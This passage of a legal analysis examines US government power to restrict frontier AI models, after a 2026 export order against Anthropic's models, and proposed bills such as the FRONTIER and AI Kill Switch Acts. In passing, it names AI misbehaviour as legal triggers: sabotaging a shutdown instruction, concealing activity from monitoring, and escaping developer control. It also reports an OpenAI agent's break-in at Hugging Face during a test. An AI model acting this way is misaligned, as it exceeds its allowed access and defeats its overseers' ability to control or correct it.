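A second D.C. Circuit ruling, eleven days after the FedEx decision, makes a challenge to Lutnick's letter look even harder. The department had restricted exports to a textile mill in Xinjiang over forced labor. The mill argued that ECRA's provision on listing dangerous foreigners covers threats such as terrorism and weapons but not human rights abuses. Judge Katsas (2022) ruled against the mill in *Changji Esquel Textile Co. Ltd. v. Raimondo*. He relied on a catch-all clause that lets the Commerce Secretary take "any other action as is necessary" to carry out the statute, unless another law prohibits it.

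Much of the case against Lutnick's letter rests on BIS's own regulations, including its definition of an export and its narrow rule on military intelligence, but Katsas doubted that breaking a regulation could ever support an ultra vires claim. BIS's support for the Remote Access Security Act would not help the developer much either, because Katsas held that an unenacted bill can't create a clear legal command.

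The developer's best argument would rest on section 4817's public comment requirement, because that requirement is in the statute itself. Government lawyers would answer that section 4817 governs one process and does not bar the Secretary from using the catch-all clause. The developer could reply that this reading would make the comment requirement pointless. Judge Katsas rejected a similar argument from the textile mill, so the government would have the advantage in the D.C. Circuit.

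One export policy on chips is easier to challenge. In August 2025, Trump announced that Nvidia could have licenses to sell certain chips to China if it paid the government 15% of the revenue. Under ECRA, "no fee may be charged" in connection with a license application. Dong (2026), in *Trump's Illegal AI Chip Export Controls, and Who Can Challenge Them*, argues that this ban is the kind of specific command that FedEx and the textile mill could not find.

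Constitutional claims are not subject to the ultra vires test. In *Webster v. Doe* (1988), the Supreme Court let a CIA employee bring constitutional claims over his dismissal, although the statute barred courts from reviewing whether the dismissal was justified. Dong applies this rule to ECRA, and an article in Lawfare applies it to Section 3252. But a developer can't relabel its statutory argument as a constitutional one, because the Court held in *Dalton v. Specter* (1994) that an official who exceeds his statutory authority does not automatically violate the Constitution.

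### Designations and defense orders

Under FASCSA, a supplier goes straight to an appeals court, the D.C. Circuit, and has 60 days from the notice to ask for review (Hickey, *Anthropic Challenges the Pentagon's Supply Chain Risk Determination*, 2026). Anthropic's *Petition for Review* (2026) is dated March 9, six days after the designation. The supplier gets a fuller review than under ECRA, but it loses one level of appeal because the case skips the trial court, and the judges normally work from the record the agency compiled.

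A developer could challenge a DPA order under the Administrative Procedure Act, but disobeying the order and waiting for the government to enforce it would be risky. Willfully disobeying a Title I order is a crime, punishable by a fine of up to $10,000 and up to a year in prison. The fine is small for a frontier developer, but its executives would take the threat of prison seriously. The DPA also protects a company that complies from damages claims by its other customers, even if a court later finds the order invalid. A developer therefore has good reason to obey the order while suing to overturn it.

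Export penalties create even more pressure. A willful violation can bring a fine of up to $1 million and up to 20 years in prison. BIS can also impose civil penalties for some violations a company did not know about, a practice FedEx failed to overturn. A developer that tried to screen out foreign users would risk these penalties if it missed a few, so Anthropic had a strong reason to shut off its models for everyone.

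### The customer that sued

The only publicly known lawsuit over the June order came from a customer. Legion LegalTech, a San Jose company that makes document-drafting and case-management software for lawyers, had a contract for access to Fable 5. Its developers included Canadians working from Canada. The company sued the government in federal court in Washington on June 23, 2026, eleven days after the shutdown. Anthropic did not join the case and, when asked about it, said it was "grateful to the administration" for working to resolve the matter, according to The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026).

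MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026) reports that Legion claimed the order exceeded the government's authority under ECRA and IEEPA and violated the Administrative Procedure Act. Legion asked the court to cancel the order and planned to seek a preliminary injunction, which would have suspended the order during the case. Its chief executive, Arthur Rothrock, feared that the government could do the same to another company, such as OpenAI, according to Business Standard's *AI startup sues US over export curbs on Anthropic's advanced models*.

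These claims faced serious obstacles. Section 4821 probably barred the Administrative Procedure Act claim, and Lutnick's letter relied on ECRA and its regulations, not on IEEPA. Legion would probably have had to meet the test that FedEx failed.

It had a much better argument that it was entitled to sue. A plaintiff in federal court must have standing, which means that it has suffered a real injury that the defendant caused and a court can remedy. Legion alleged a concrete injury when it said in its complaint, quoted in The Star's *Anthropic customer sues US over losing access to Fable AI model*, that each day of the order "sidelines its engineers".

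Causation was less simple because Lutnick's letter gave orders to Anthropic, not Legion. According to TechRadar's *'Way out of line'*, the complaint said that Anthropic "took no independent action" and had obeyed under threat of penalties. The Supreme Court accepted this kind of reasoning in *Bennett v. Spear* (1997), where one agency's opinion effectively controlled what another agency did. Government lawyers could have replied that the letter never required Anthropic to cut off Americans, so Legion's American staff lost access through Anthropic's own decision. That reply would not have worked for the Canadian developers, because the letter covered them.

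A court could also have remedied the injury. Anthropic began restoring Fable 5 the day after the controls ended, which suggests that a ruling against the order would have restored Legion's access.

Other outsiders might have standing in a similar case. Dong explains that courts recognize injuries to competitors and to states that can show they lost specific tax revenue. A security company left off the government's June 26 list for Mythos 5 could therefore have argued that a rival on the list gained an advantage.

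No judge ruled on any of this. *Legal Tech Co. Drops Suit After Anthropic Embargo Is Lifted* (Sawicki, 2026) reports that Lutnick lifted the controls on June 30 and that Legion voluntarily dropped its claims within days. Legion was represented by Spencer Fane, the firm that criticized the terms on which Lutnick lifted the controls. One of its lawyers, Diana Shutzer, said the case was about whether an agency could cut off commercial AI "without warning, without evidence, and without process" (Spencer Fane, *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*, 2026).

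### Can the government end a case by backing down?

If Legion had continued, the government would probably have argued that the case was moot, meaning the court had nothing left to fix. A claim for lost revenue might have prevented dismissal, but in this kind of lawsuit a court can only stop or cancel an official action, not award money.

Agencies have ended export cases this way before. After the State Department told one exporter that it would stop denying the company's license applications, the D.C. Circuit (2007) dismissed the exporter's appeal and vacated the lower court's judgment. In 2021, while a publisher of 3D-printed gun files was waiting for a ruling on a preliminary injunction, the government told the judge that the case was moot because the State Department no longer regulated exports of the files (*Defense Distributed et al v. United States Department of State et al*, W.D.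 Tex. 2023).

A defendant can't always escape a ruling by stopping what it was doing. In *FBI v. Fikre* (2024), the government had taken an American off the No Fly List and said it would not relist him based on the information it then had. The Supreme Court unanimously let his lawsuit continue because the government had not ruled out relisting him if he did the same things again. Lutnick's June 30 letter offers even less assurance, since he expressly reserved the power to restore the license requirement.

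Courts also make an exception for disputes that are too short-lived for a court to resolve and likely to happen again to the same plaintiff. Eighteen days is too short. Anthropic could plausibly have shown that it faced another order, and Legion could have shown that it still depended on Anthropic. The government would have answered that any new order would rest on new facts. Legion had a reasonable case for continuing the lawsuit, but as a small company it had little reason to pay for it once its engineers were back at work.

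### What the developer is owed

The Fifth Amendment forbids the government from taking away liberty or property without due process of law, which usually requires notice and a chance to respond. The Supreme Court held in *Bi-Metallic Investment Co. v. State Board of Equalization* (1915) that due process does not entitle everyone affected by a general rule to a hearing. BIS could therefore issue its November chip rule without hearing from each exporter. The June letter named one company and two models, so Anthropic had a much stronger claim to be heard.

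The government could reply that Anthropic had no right to export anything. In *Buttfield v. Stranahan* (1904), a case about imported tea, the Court said nobody has a vested right to trade with foreign nations. This argument is weaker for subscriptions that foreign customers had already bought. A licensing law could avoid some of this uncertainty. Mark and Scher consider the due process risk of such a law negligible, but they advise officials to define what a developer is entitled to and when that entitlement begins.

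When a company has a right to be heard, courts weigh the harm to the company, the risk of a mistake and the government's need to act quickly. In a real emergency, officials can act first and hold the hearing afterwards. The Supreme Court let Chicago do this with spoiled poultry in *North American Cold Storage Co. v. Chicago* (1908). Officials could make the same argument about a model that might help hackers over a weekend. But Anthropic said the letter gave no specific details of the danger, and without them a company can't answer the government's claim, even at a later hearing.

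A company that challenges a restriction may not be allowed to see the classified evidence behind it. In 2012, President Obama ordered a Chinese-owned company to sell wind farms near a Navy site in Oregon. In *Ralls Corp. v. Committee on Foreign Investment* (2014), the D.C. Circuit held that the company was entitled to see the unclassified evidence and have a chance to rebut it, but not to see classified material. Under that rule, the company in the June dispute could probably have seen the report by Amazon's researchers but not the NSA's classified analysis of it.

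Judges can read the classified evidence in private, as FASCSA provides, but the developer then has to answer evidence it has never seen. In a 2012 terrorism-sanctions case, *Al Haramain Islamic Foundation v. Department of the Treasury*, the Ninth Circuit suggested two partial solutions: an unclassified summary, or access for a lawyer with a security clearance. Even a developer that wins on due process may get only a better hearing. The *Ralls* ruling gave the company access to evidence but left the order to sell in place.

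### Does the government have to pay?

The Fifth Amendment also requires compensation when the government takes private property for public use. A developer could seek the money in the Court of Federal Claims, but the claim would not normally stop the order.

Forbidding a sale rarely counts as a taking. In 1942, the War Production Board ordered many gold mines to close to free miners for work the war effort needed more. The Supreme Court held in *United States v. Central Eureka Mining Co.* (1958) that the government owed the owners nothing, because it had not taken over the mines or used them. Anthropic also kept its property in June 2026, and it lost sales for 18 days, while the mines stayed closed for more than two years. A permanent ban on an expensive model would give a developer a better claim. A court would then consider the size of the loss, what the developer could reasonably have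 expected when it invested, and the nature of the government's action.

Customers like Legion would have almost no claim. In 1918, the government requisitioned a steel company's entire output for the year, so Omnia Commercial Company could not get steel it had a contract to buy. In *Omnia Commercial Co. v. United States* (1923), the Court held that the government had frustrated the contract but had not taken it.

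The developer would have a much stronger claim if officials seized a copy of the weights. The Supreme Court has recognized trade secrets as property, and in *Horne v. Department of Agriculture* (2015) it held that the government must pay when it takes part of a farmer's raisin crop.

### Eighteen days against seven months

| Restriction in 2026 | Began | First court ruling | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
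| Section 3252 designation | March 3 | March 26: suspended | August 27: struck down |
| FASCSA designation | March 3 | April 8: left in force | September 25: upheld |
| Export order | June 12 | None | June 30: lifted by Lutnick |

The FASCSA ruling came almost seven months after the designation, even though the D.C. Circuit expedited the case and heard arguments on May 19. At that pace, an export order could be in force for much of a model's commercial life before a court ruled on it. A developer facing a short order would therefore have to win emergency relief or, in practice, negotiate.

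To get a preliminary injunction, a plaintiff must show that it will probably win, that it will probably suffer irreparable harm in the meantime, and that fairness to both sides and the public interest favor pausing the order. Legion had a good argument on harm when it said that ground lost to competitors during a suspension "cannot be regained after the fact". But in April, the D.C. Circuit left the Pentagon's designation of Anthropic as a supply-chain risk in force, even though the judges accepted that Anthropic would probably suffer "some degree of irreparable harm" and had raised "novel and difficult questions", according to NTD's *Federal Appeals Court Allows Pentagon to Designate Anthropic as a Supply-Chain Risk*. They refused to pause the designation because doing so would have made the military keep dealing with a supplier it did not want.

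An export order does not raise that problem, since it would not require the military to buy anything. The government would argue instead that a mistaken injunction could let a foreign attacker use the model before an appeal. The developer would have more difficulty showing that it will probably win. The textile mill in Xinjiang lost its request for an injunction on that point alone, and a developer relying on ultra vires review would face the same test.

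A customer who wins in court might not restore access for everyone. In *Trump v. CASA* (2025), the Supreme Court held that federal courts generally can't issue injunctions broader than the plaintiff needs. The Court left open whether judges can cancel a rule for everyone under the Administrative Procedure Act, but ECRA exempts export orders from that act. A judge who agreed with Legion might therefore have let Anthropic restore access only for Legion. Anthropic, as the company named in the letter, could have asked for an injunction covering all its users.

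## What could Congress enact, and what do the current bills propose?

Congress could settle many of these disputes by passing a law written for AI. In July 2026, Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced a bill that would let the Department of Homeland Security shut down AI systems. In their announcement, *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (Office of Congressman Ted Lieu, 2026), they complained that the Commerce Department had had to "awkwardly use an export law" against Anthropic's models.

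### The power over interstate commerce

The Constitution lets Congress regulate commerce among the states and with foreign nations. The Supreme Court reads this to cover goods and services that cross state lines and local economic activity that substantially affects the national market. In *Wickard v. Filburn* (1942), the Court let the government penalize an Ohio farmer for growing too much wheat, even though he used the extra on his own farm, because many farmers doing the same would affect the national price. It applied the same reasoning to homegrown medical cannabis in *Gonzales v. Raich* (2005).

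A frontier developer is a much easier case than the farmer. It sells hosted access over the internet to customers in every state. If it gives its weights away instead, they cross state lines whenever someone in another state downloads them.

Congress's commerce power is least certain to reach a model that a company uses only internally. But a company that spends a billion dollars on a model to speed up its own research is plainly engaged in economic activity, and *Wickard* and *Raich* would probably cover it. The Court has limited the commerce power mostly for noneconomic activity, such as carrying a gun near a school. In 2012, five justices also concluded that Congress can't use this power to make people buy health insurance. Neither limit helps a company already in the AI business.

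Congress can also write the connection to commerce into a bill. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), on oversight of frontier models, covers only those "made available or used in interstate or foreign commerce".

### What a clear law would fix

A new statute could cover both domestic and foreign sales, so officials would not have to prove that hosted access is an export. They also would not have to find that a model is scarce, as they might under the Defense Production Act, or identify a foreign interest, as they must under IEEPA. If Congress expressly authorized an official to suspend a frontier model, the major questions doctrine would be little help to a developer. Congress could also replace the very narrow court review of export orders with ordinary judicial review.

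A new law can also take power away from officials. The July text of the FRONTIER Act would make its emergency orders the only way the executive branch, including the President, could restrict a frontier model because of an "imminent catastrophic risk". A developer could sue to stop any other order issued on that ground. An order like Lutnick's would be unenforceable under the Act if he justified it by citing such a risk.

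This clause doesn't cover restrictions based on smaller dangers, so an official who wanted to keep using export law would have a reason to describe a threat as less than catastrophic.

### What it would not fix

A statute can't override the First Amendment, so if releasing a model is speech, a licensing law would need the safeguards required by *Freedman v. Maryland*. The FRONTIER Act's July text might not provide them. An initial, provisional order could last 45 days, and a court could not review whether it complied with the statute until the Commerce Secretary issued a final order. The developer would then have to sue, whereas *Freedman* requires the government to sue.

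The bill lets developers immediately bring claims that "this section" or the Secretary's authority is unconstitutional. It is less clear whether a developer could also immediately challenge a particular order as a violation of its rights.

Developers would also keep their right to due process. The FRONTIER Act would give them much more process than Anthropic got in June. They would get notice and a chance to fix the problem before an order, unless the danger is too urgent, and a hearing at which they could see all the information the Secretary relied on. The hearing provision has no exception for classified evidence, so the intelligence agencies would probably ask Congress for one.

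A nondelegation challenge would be weak against a bill that defines the danger in numbers. It would be stronger against a power to limit how fast AI improves, but would probably still fail.

### Six proposals

Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) in the House on July 23. It would create a licensing system for auditors but would not require developers to get approval before releasing a model. The largest developers, those with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years, would have to hire a licensed auditor to assess how well they control catastrophic risks. The auditor would report to the government at least every six months.

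On November 19, Trahan published a summary of a revised version. *Policy can still work on short timelines* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that the revision adds a category of catastrophic risk from recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds more capable AI. Obernolte has not formally joined the new version.

Two stronger proposals appeared in early December. Senator Adam Schiff, a Democrat, introduced the MONITOR Act on December 3, according to Targeted News Service. It would require approval before a developer releases an advanced model. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) observes that this would in effect turn the Trump administration's current practice into law.

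The SAFE AI Act, a House discussion draft, has been described as the strongest of the recent bills. It would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before the companies use or release them. The Commerce Department's testing office could also limit how quickly a developer's models gain capabilities, which would in effect let it ban fully automated AI research. Developers would be liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties. The sponsors are Democrats Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer and Republican Celeste Maloy. In her office's *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), Jacobs describes the draft's emergency power as a targeted one for "serious and immediate danger". Most of the draft's other measures would take 18 months to start.

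The *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), a narrower House bill from Lieu and Moran, would require large AI companies to keep the ability to shut their systems down and would let Homeland Security order a shutdown after certain incidents.

Anthropic circulated its own draft bill, which Politico published on October 16. The draft would let the government block a model only over an imminent risk of mass casualties or more than $1 billion in damage from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026). The government would have to prove that risk to a court, as Stanciuc explains in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026).

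The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, would permanently outlaw some AI systems. Its summary defines superintelligence as AI that can "match or exceed human cognitive performance and capabilities" or that could dominate humans, according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). The first part could be hard to apply, because models already outperform people at many tasks and a court would have to decide how many are enough.

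The first table compares when officials could act under each proposal. A dash means that the summaries named above do not address the point.

| Proposal | Status on December 5, 2026 | Trigger | Who decides | What they must show |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (July text) | In a House committee; revision outlined | A model's development, release or internal use presents an imminent catastrophic risk | Commerce Secretary | A preliminary determination at first, then a written finding with its factual basis |
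| MONITOR Act | Introduced in the Senate | Release of an advanced model | A new Commerce Department regulator | — |
| SAFE AI Act | Discussion draft | Internal use or release of a frontier model | Commerce Secretary, after government testing | The model seems unacceptably dangerous |
| AI Kill Switch Act | In a House committee | A listed incident has happened | Homeland Security Secretary, after consulting Commerce and intelligence officials | A determination that the incident occurred |
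| Anthropic's October draft | Not introduced; under revision | An imminent risk of a listed disaster | A court, at the government's request | Proof of the imminent risk |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Introduced; not law | Developing or deploying superintelligence | — | The system meets the definition |

The second table compares what would happen next.

| Proposal | Emergency power | Court review | State laws |
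|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (July text) | Suspend or restrict a model for up to 45 days, then for renewable 90-day periods | Federal district court in Washington, after a final order | Overrides some; the November revision would keep stronger ones |
| MONITOR Act | Block a dangerous model | — | Keeps stronger ones |
| SAFE AI Act | Halt a model, starting almost immediately after the law passes | — | Keeps stronger ones |
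| AI Kill Switch Act | Slow, suspend or shut down a system, with no time limit in the text | D.C. Circuit, on a petition filed within 60 days | No general override |
| Anthropic's October draft | Block a model's release or use | Needed before the government can block the model | Overrides some |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | None needed for banned systems | — | — |

### One dangerous model under two bills

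Suppose a developer's auditor finds that a model can write working attacks on the control systems of water utilities. The developer has been selling hosted access to the model for three weeks, and nobody has used it for such attacks yet.

Under the July text of the FRONTIER Act, the auditor would have 72 hours to refer an imminent catastrophic risk to the Commerce Secretary. The Secretary would have to make a preliminary determination that the model could materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The danger would have to be "present or impending". The order could then proceed as follows:

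- *Day 0:* The Secretary serves a provisional order, which takes effect at once. It can cover the whole model or only some users or uses, and it must describe the danger and state the conditions for lifting the order.
- *Day 10:* The developer's time to ask for a hearing runs out.
- *Day 40:* The Secretary must decide the outcome of the hearing by now, if the developer waited until day 10 to ask. The department has to show that "adequate evidence" supports the order.
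- *Day 45:* The provisional order lapses unless the Secretary has replaced it with a final order, which lasts up to 90 days and is renewable.

The developer could challenge a final order as arbitrary or contrary to law. The court would have to set a schedule within ten days, but the bill sets no deadline for a ruling. If the Secretary let the provisional order lapse, a court might never decide whether that order complied with the statute. The Secretary could not simply issue another provisional order on the same facts.

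The developer might argue, as Anthropic did in June, that rival models can write the same attacks. This would be harder under the FRONTIER Act, because the bill excludes risks from information only if people can already get it from "a source other than a foundation model". The developer could still point out that another part of the definition covers only help that isn't "publicly available", and a rival's product arguably is.

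Under the AI Kill Switch Act, Homeland Security could respond to an auditor's discovery by investigating and issuing subpoenas, but it could not yet order a shutdown. It could do that only after a "covered incident" had occurred outside structured testing. The bill lists sabotage of a shutdown instruction, concealment from monitoring, loss of control, and unintended conduct by the system that causes at least 10 deaths or $100 million in damage.

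If criminals then used the model to cause $100 million in damage, the department could argue that the developer never intended this and order a shutdown. The developer would have 48 hours to ask for reconsideration, and the order would stay in force meanwhile. The Secretary would have five days to answer, and silence would count as a refusal. The developer could also go to the D.C. Circuit, but the bill sets no deadline for a ruling. Defying the order could cost up to $20 million a day.

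Lieu's office presented the bill as an answer to the problem with Fable 5, but the shutdown power would probably not have covered that problem, because no attack is publicly known to have taken place. The office also cited an OpenAI agent's break-in at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. That break-in may not qualify either, because it began during a test with an unreleased model, as Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) notes. The FRONTIER Act deals much better with a danger that someone finds before it causes harm, but its drawback is that it lets an official act on a prediction.

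### State AI laws

Congress can override state laws on a subject it regulates, and the override provisions have been the most contested part of the House bills. The FRONTIER Act grew out of Obernolte and Trahan's June draft, the Great American AI Act, which would have blocked state laws on AI model development for three years, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. Representative Scott Peters, in a statement published by Obernolte's office, defended uniform standards over "a fifty-state patchwork". But 203 state lawmakers from 42 states warned that technology companies would use the June provision to challenge state laws in court, as Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) reports. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, considered the draft the best federal framework yet proposed, but thought its broad override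 made it harmful on balance. The July bill narrowed the override to new duties on transparency, outside audits and incident reporting, and left states free to protect minors and to enforce general consumer and civil rights laws. Trahan's November revision would override only weaker state rules. Anthropic's October draft would also have overridden some state laws, but the company said the override wording was not precise enough and promised to rewrite it.

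### Licensing, emergency powers or neither?

Supporters of licensing want officials to check a model before anyone can misuse it. The case for checking first is strongest for published weights, because no emergency order can recall them. Nat Purser of the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, which supports mandatory audits, says in AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026) that oversight gets harder as models become more powerful, and that it is becoming harder to understand why they act as they do. If so, waiting for visible signs of danger is risky.

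Representative Pramila Jayapal would go further than Schiff and license the companies themselves. Her framework, described in Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026), would require AI companies worth $1 billion or more to get Congress's approval to operate, and reapproval every ten years. This would give politicians direct control over which companies survive, which is hard to justify as a safety measure when an agency could apply the same standard to every company.

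Others want the government to intervene only when it can show a grave and immediate danger. Most models would then be released on schedule, and a judge could review the evidence against the few that officials blocked. Anthropic's October draft took this approach, and a spokesperson called its policies sensible and said the company had advocated them since June. Safety advocates thought the draft made it too hard to block a model. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, argued that it might make a dangerous release legally harder to prevent than it is today. That criticism is fair only if courts would uphold something like the June order, because the government's present powers are so uncertain.

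On November 30, Anthropic's Amodei went further and proposed mandatory risk assessments before companies train advanced models or use them internally, as well as independent testing, with government power to block unsafe models, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026). The National's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei calls for AI guardrails and delays Claude update* (2026) reports that developers would also have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a new frontier model to train its successor. Amodei still rejects a complete pause, partly because he fears that authoritarian states would build advanced AI first. Casar replied that slowing down is not enough.

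Opponents of any approval power worry about capture, in which an industry gains control of its regulator. A rich developer can afford months of testing and a large legal staff, but a new competitor may not be able to. The regulator will also depend on the biggest companies for much of its expertise. Anthropic's draft would have let developers pay their own evaluators, provided the payment didn't depend on the results. Defenders of the FRONTIER Act point to its conflict-of-interest rules for auditors. The head of Fathom, which supports the bill, prefers competing auditors to fixed rules that technology will overtake, according to a statement on Capitol Releases.

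The other fear is that a President could use an approval power to punish a company that criticizes the administration. The two courts that examined Anthropic's supply-chain designation disagreed about whether it was such a punishment. Emergency powers carry this risk too. The FRONTIER Act would give the final decision to the Commerce Secretary, a political appointee, who would have to consult the department's AI security chief but could overrule them.

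Critics of licensing have a strong case against a vague standard applied in secret. But officials would still influence releases if Congress rejected every bill, because the administration already reviews models under a framework it won't publish. A law with a stated standard, a deadline and review by a judge would give a disfavored company more protection than it has now. Because the law would also give power to every later President, these three details matter more than whether Congress calls the system licensing.

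### Prospects in the next Congress

All of the introduced bills will expire when this Congress ends in early January 2027. *Democrats prepare to battle over AI regulation* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026) reports that Lieu wants his bill passed before then, and that Brett Guthrie, the Republican chairman of the House Energy and Commerce Committee, has said he supports a kill switch for models that "go rogue". *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that in September Obernolte hoped for a November hearing on the FRONTIER Act and thought a combined AI bill could reach the House floor in December. That timeline looks unlikely now that Trahan is promoting a version Obernolte has not joined.

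*November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Democrats will control both chambers in January, with at least 259 seats to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate. Most bills need 60 Senate votes to overcome a filibuster, so at least four Republicans would have to vote with the Democrats. Overriding a veto by President Trump would take two-thirds of each chamber, which would require about 31 Republicans in the House and 11 in the Senate if every member voted.

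Trump has resisted measures that might slow the industry down. Democrats disagree about what to pass and who should write it. Hakeem Jeffries, who is set to become Speaker, has not ruled out a special House committee on AI, but some incoming committee leaders are lobbying against one because it would take work from their own committees. Supporters of a licensing system would have trouble finding enough Republican votes. A narrower bill with an emergency power and outside audits has a better chance, since Republicans have already sponsored both ideas.
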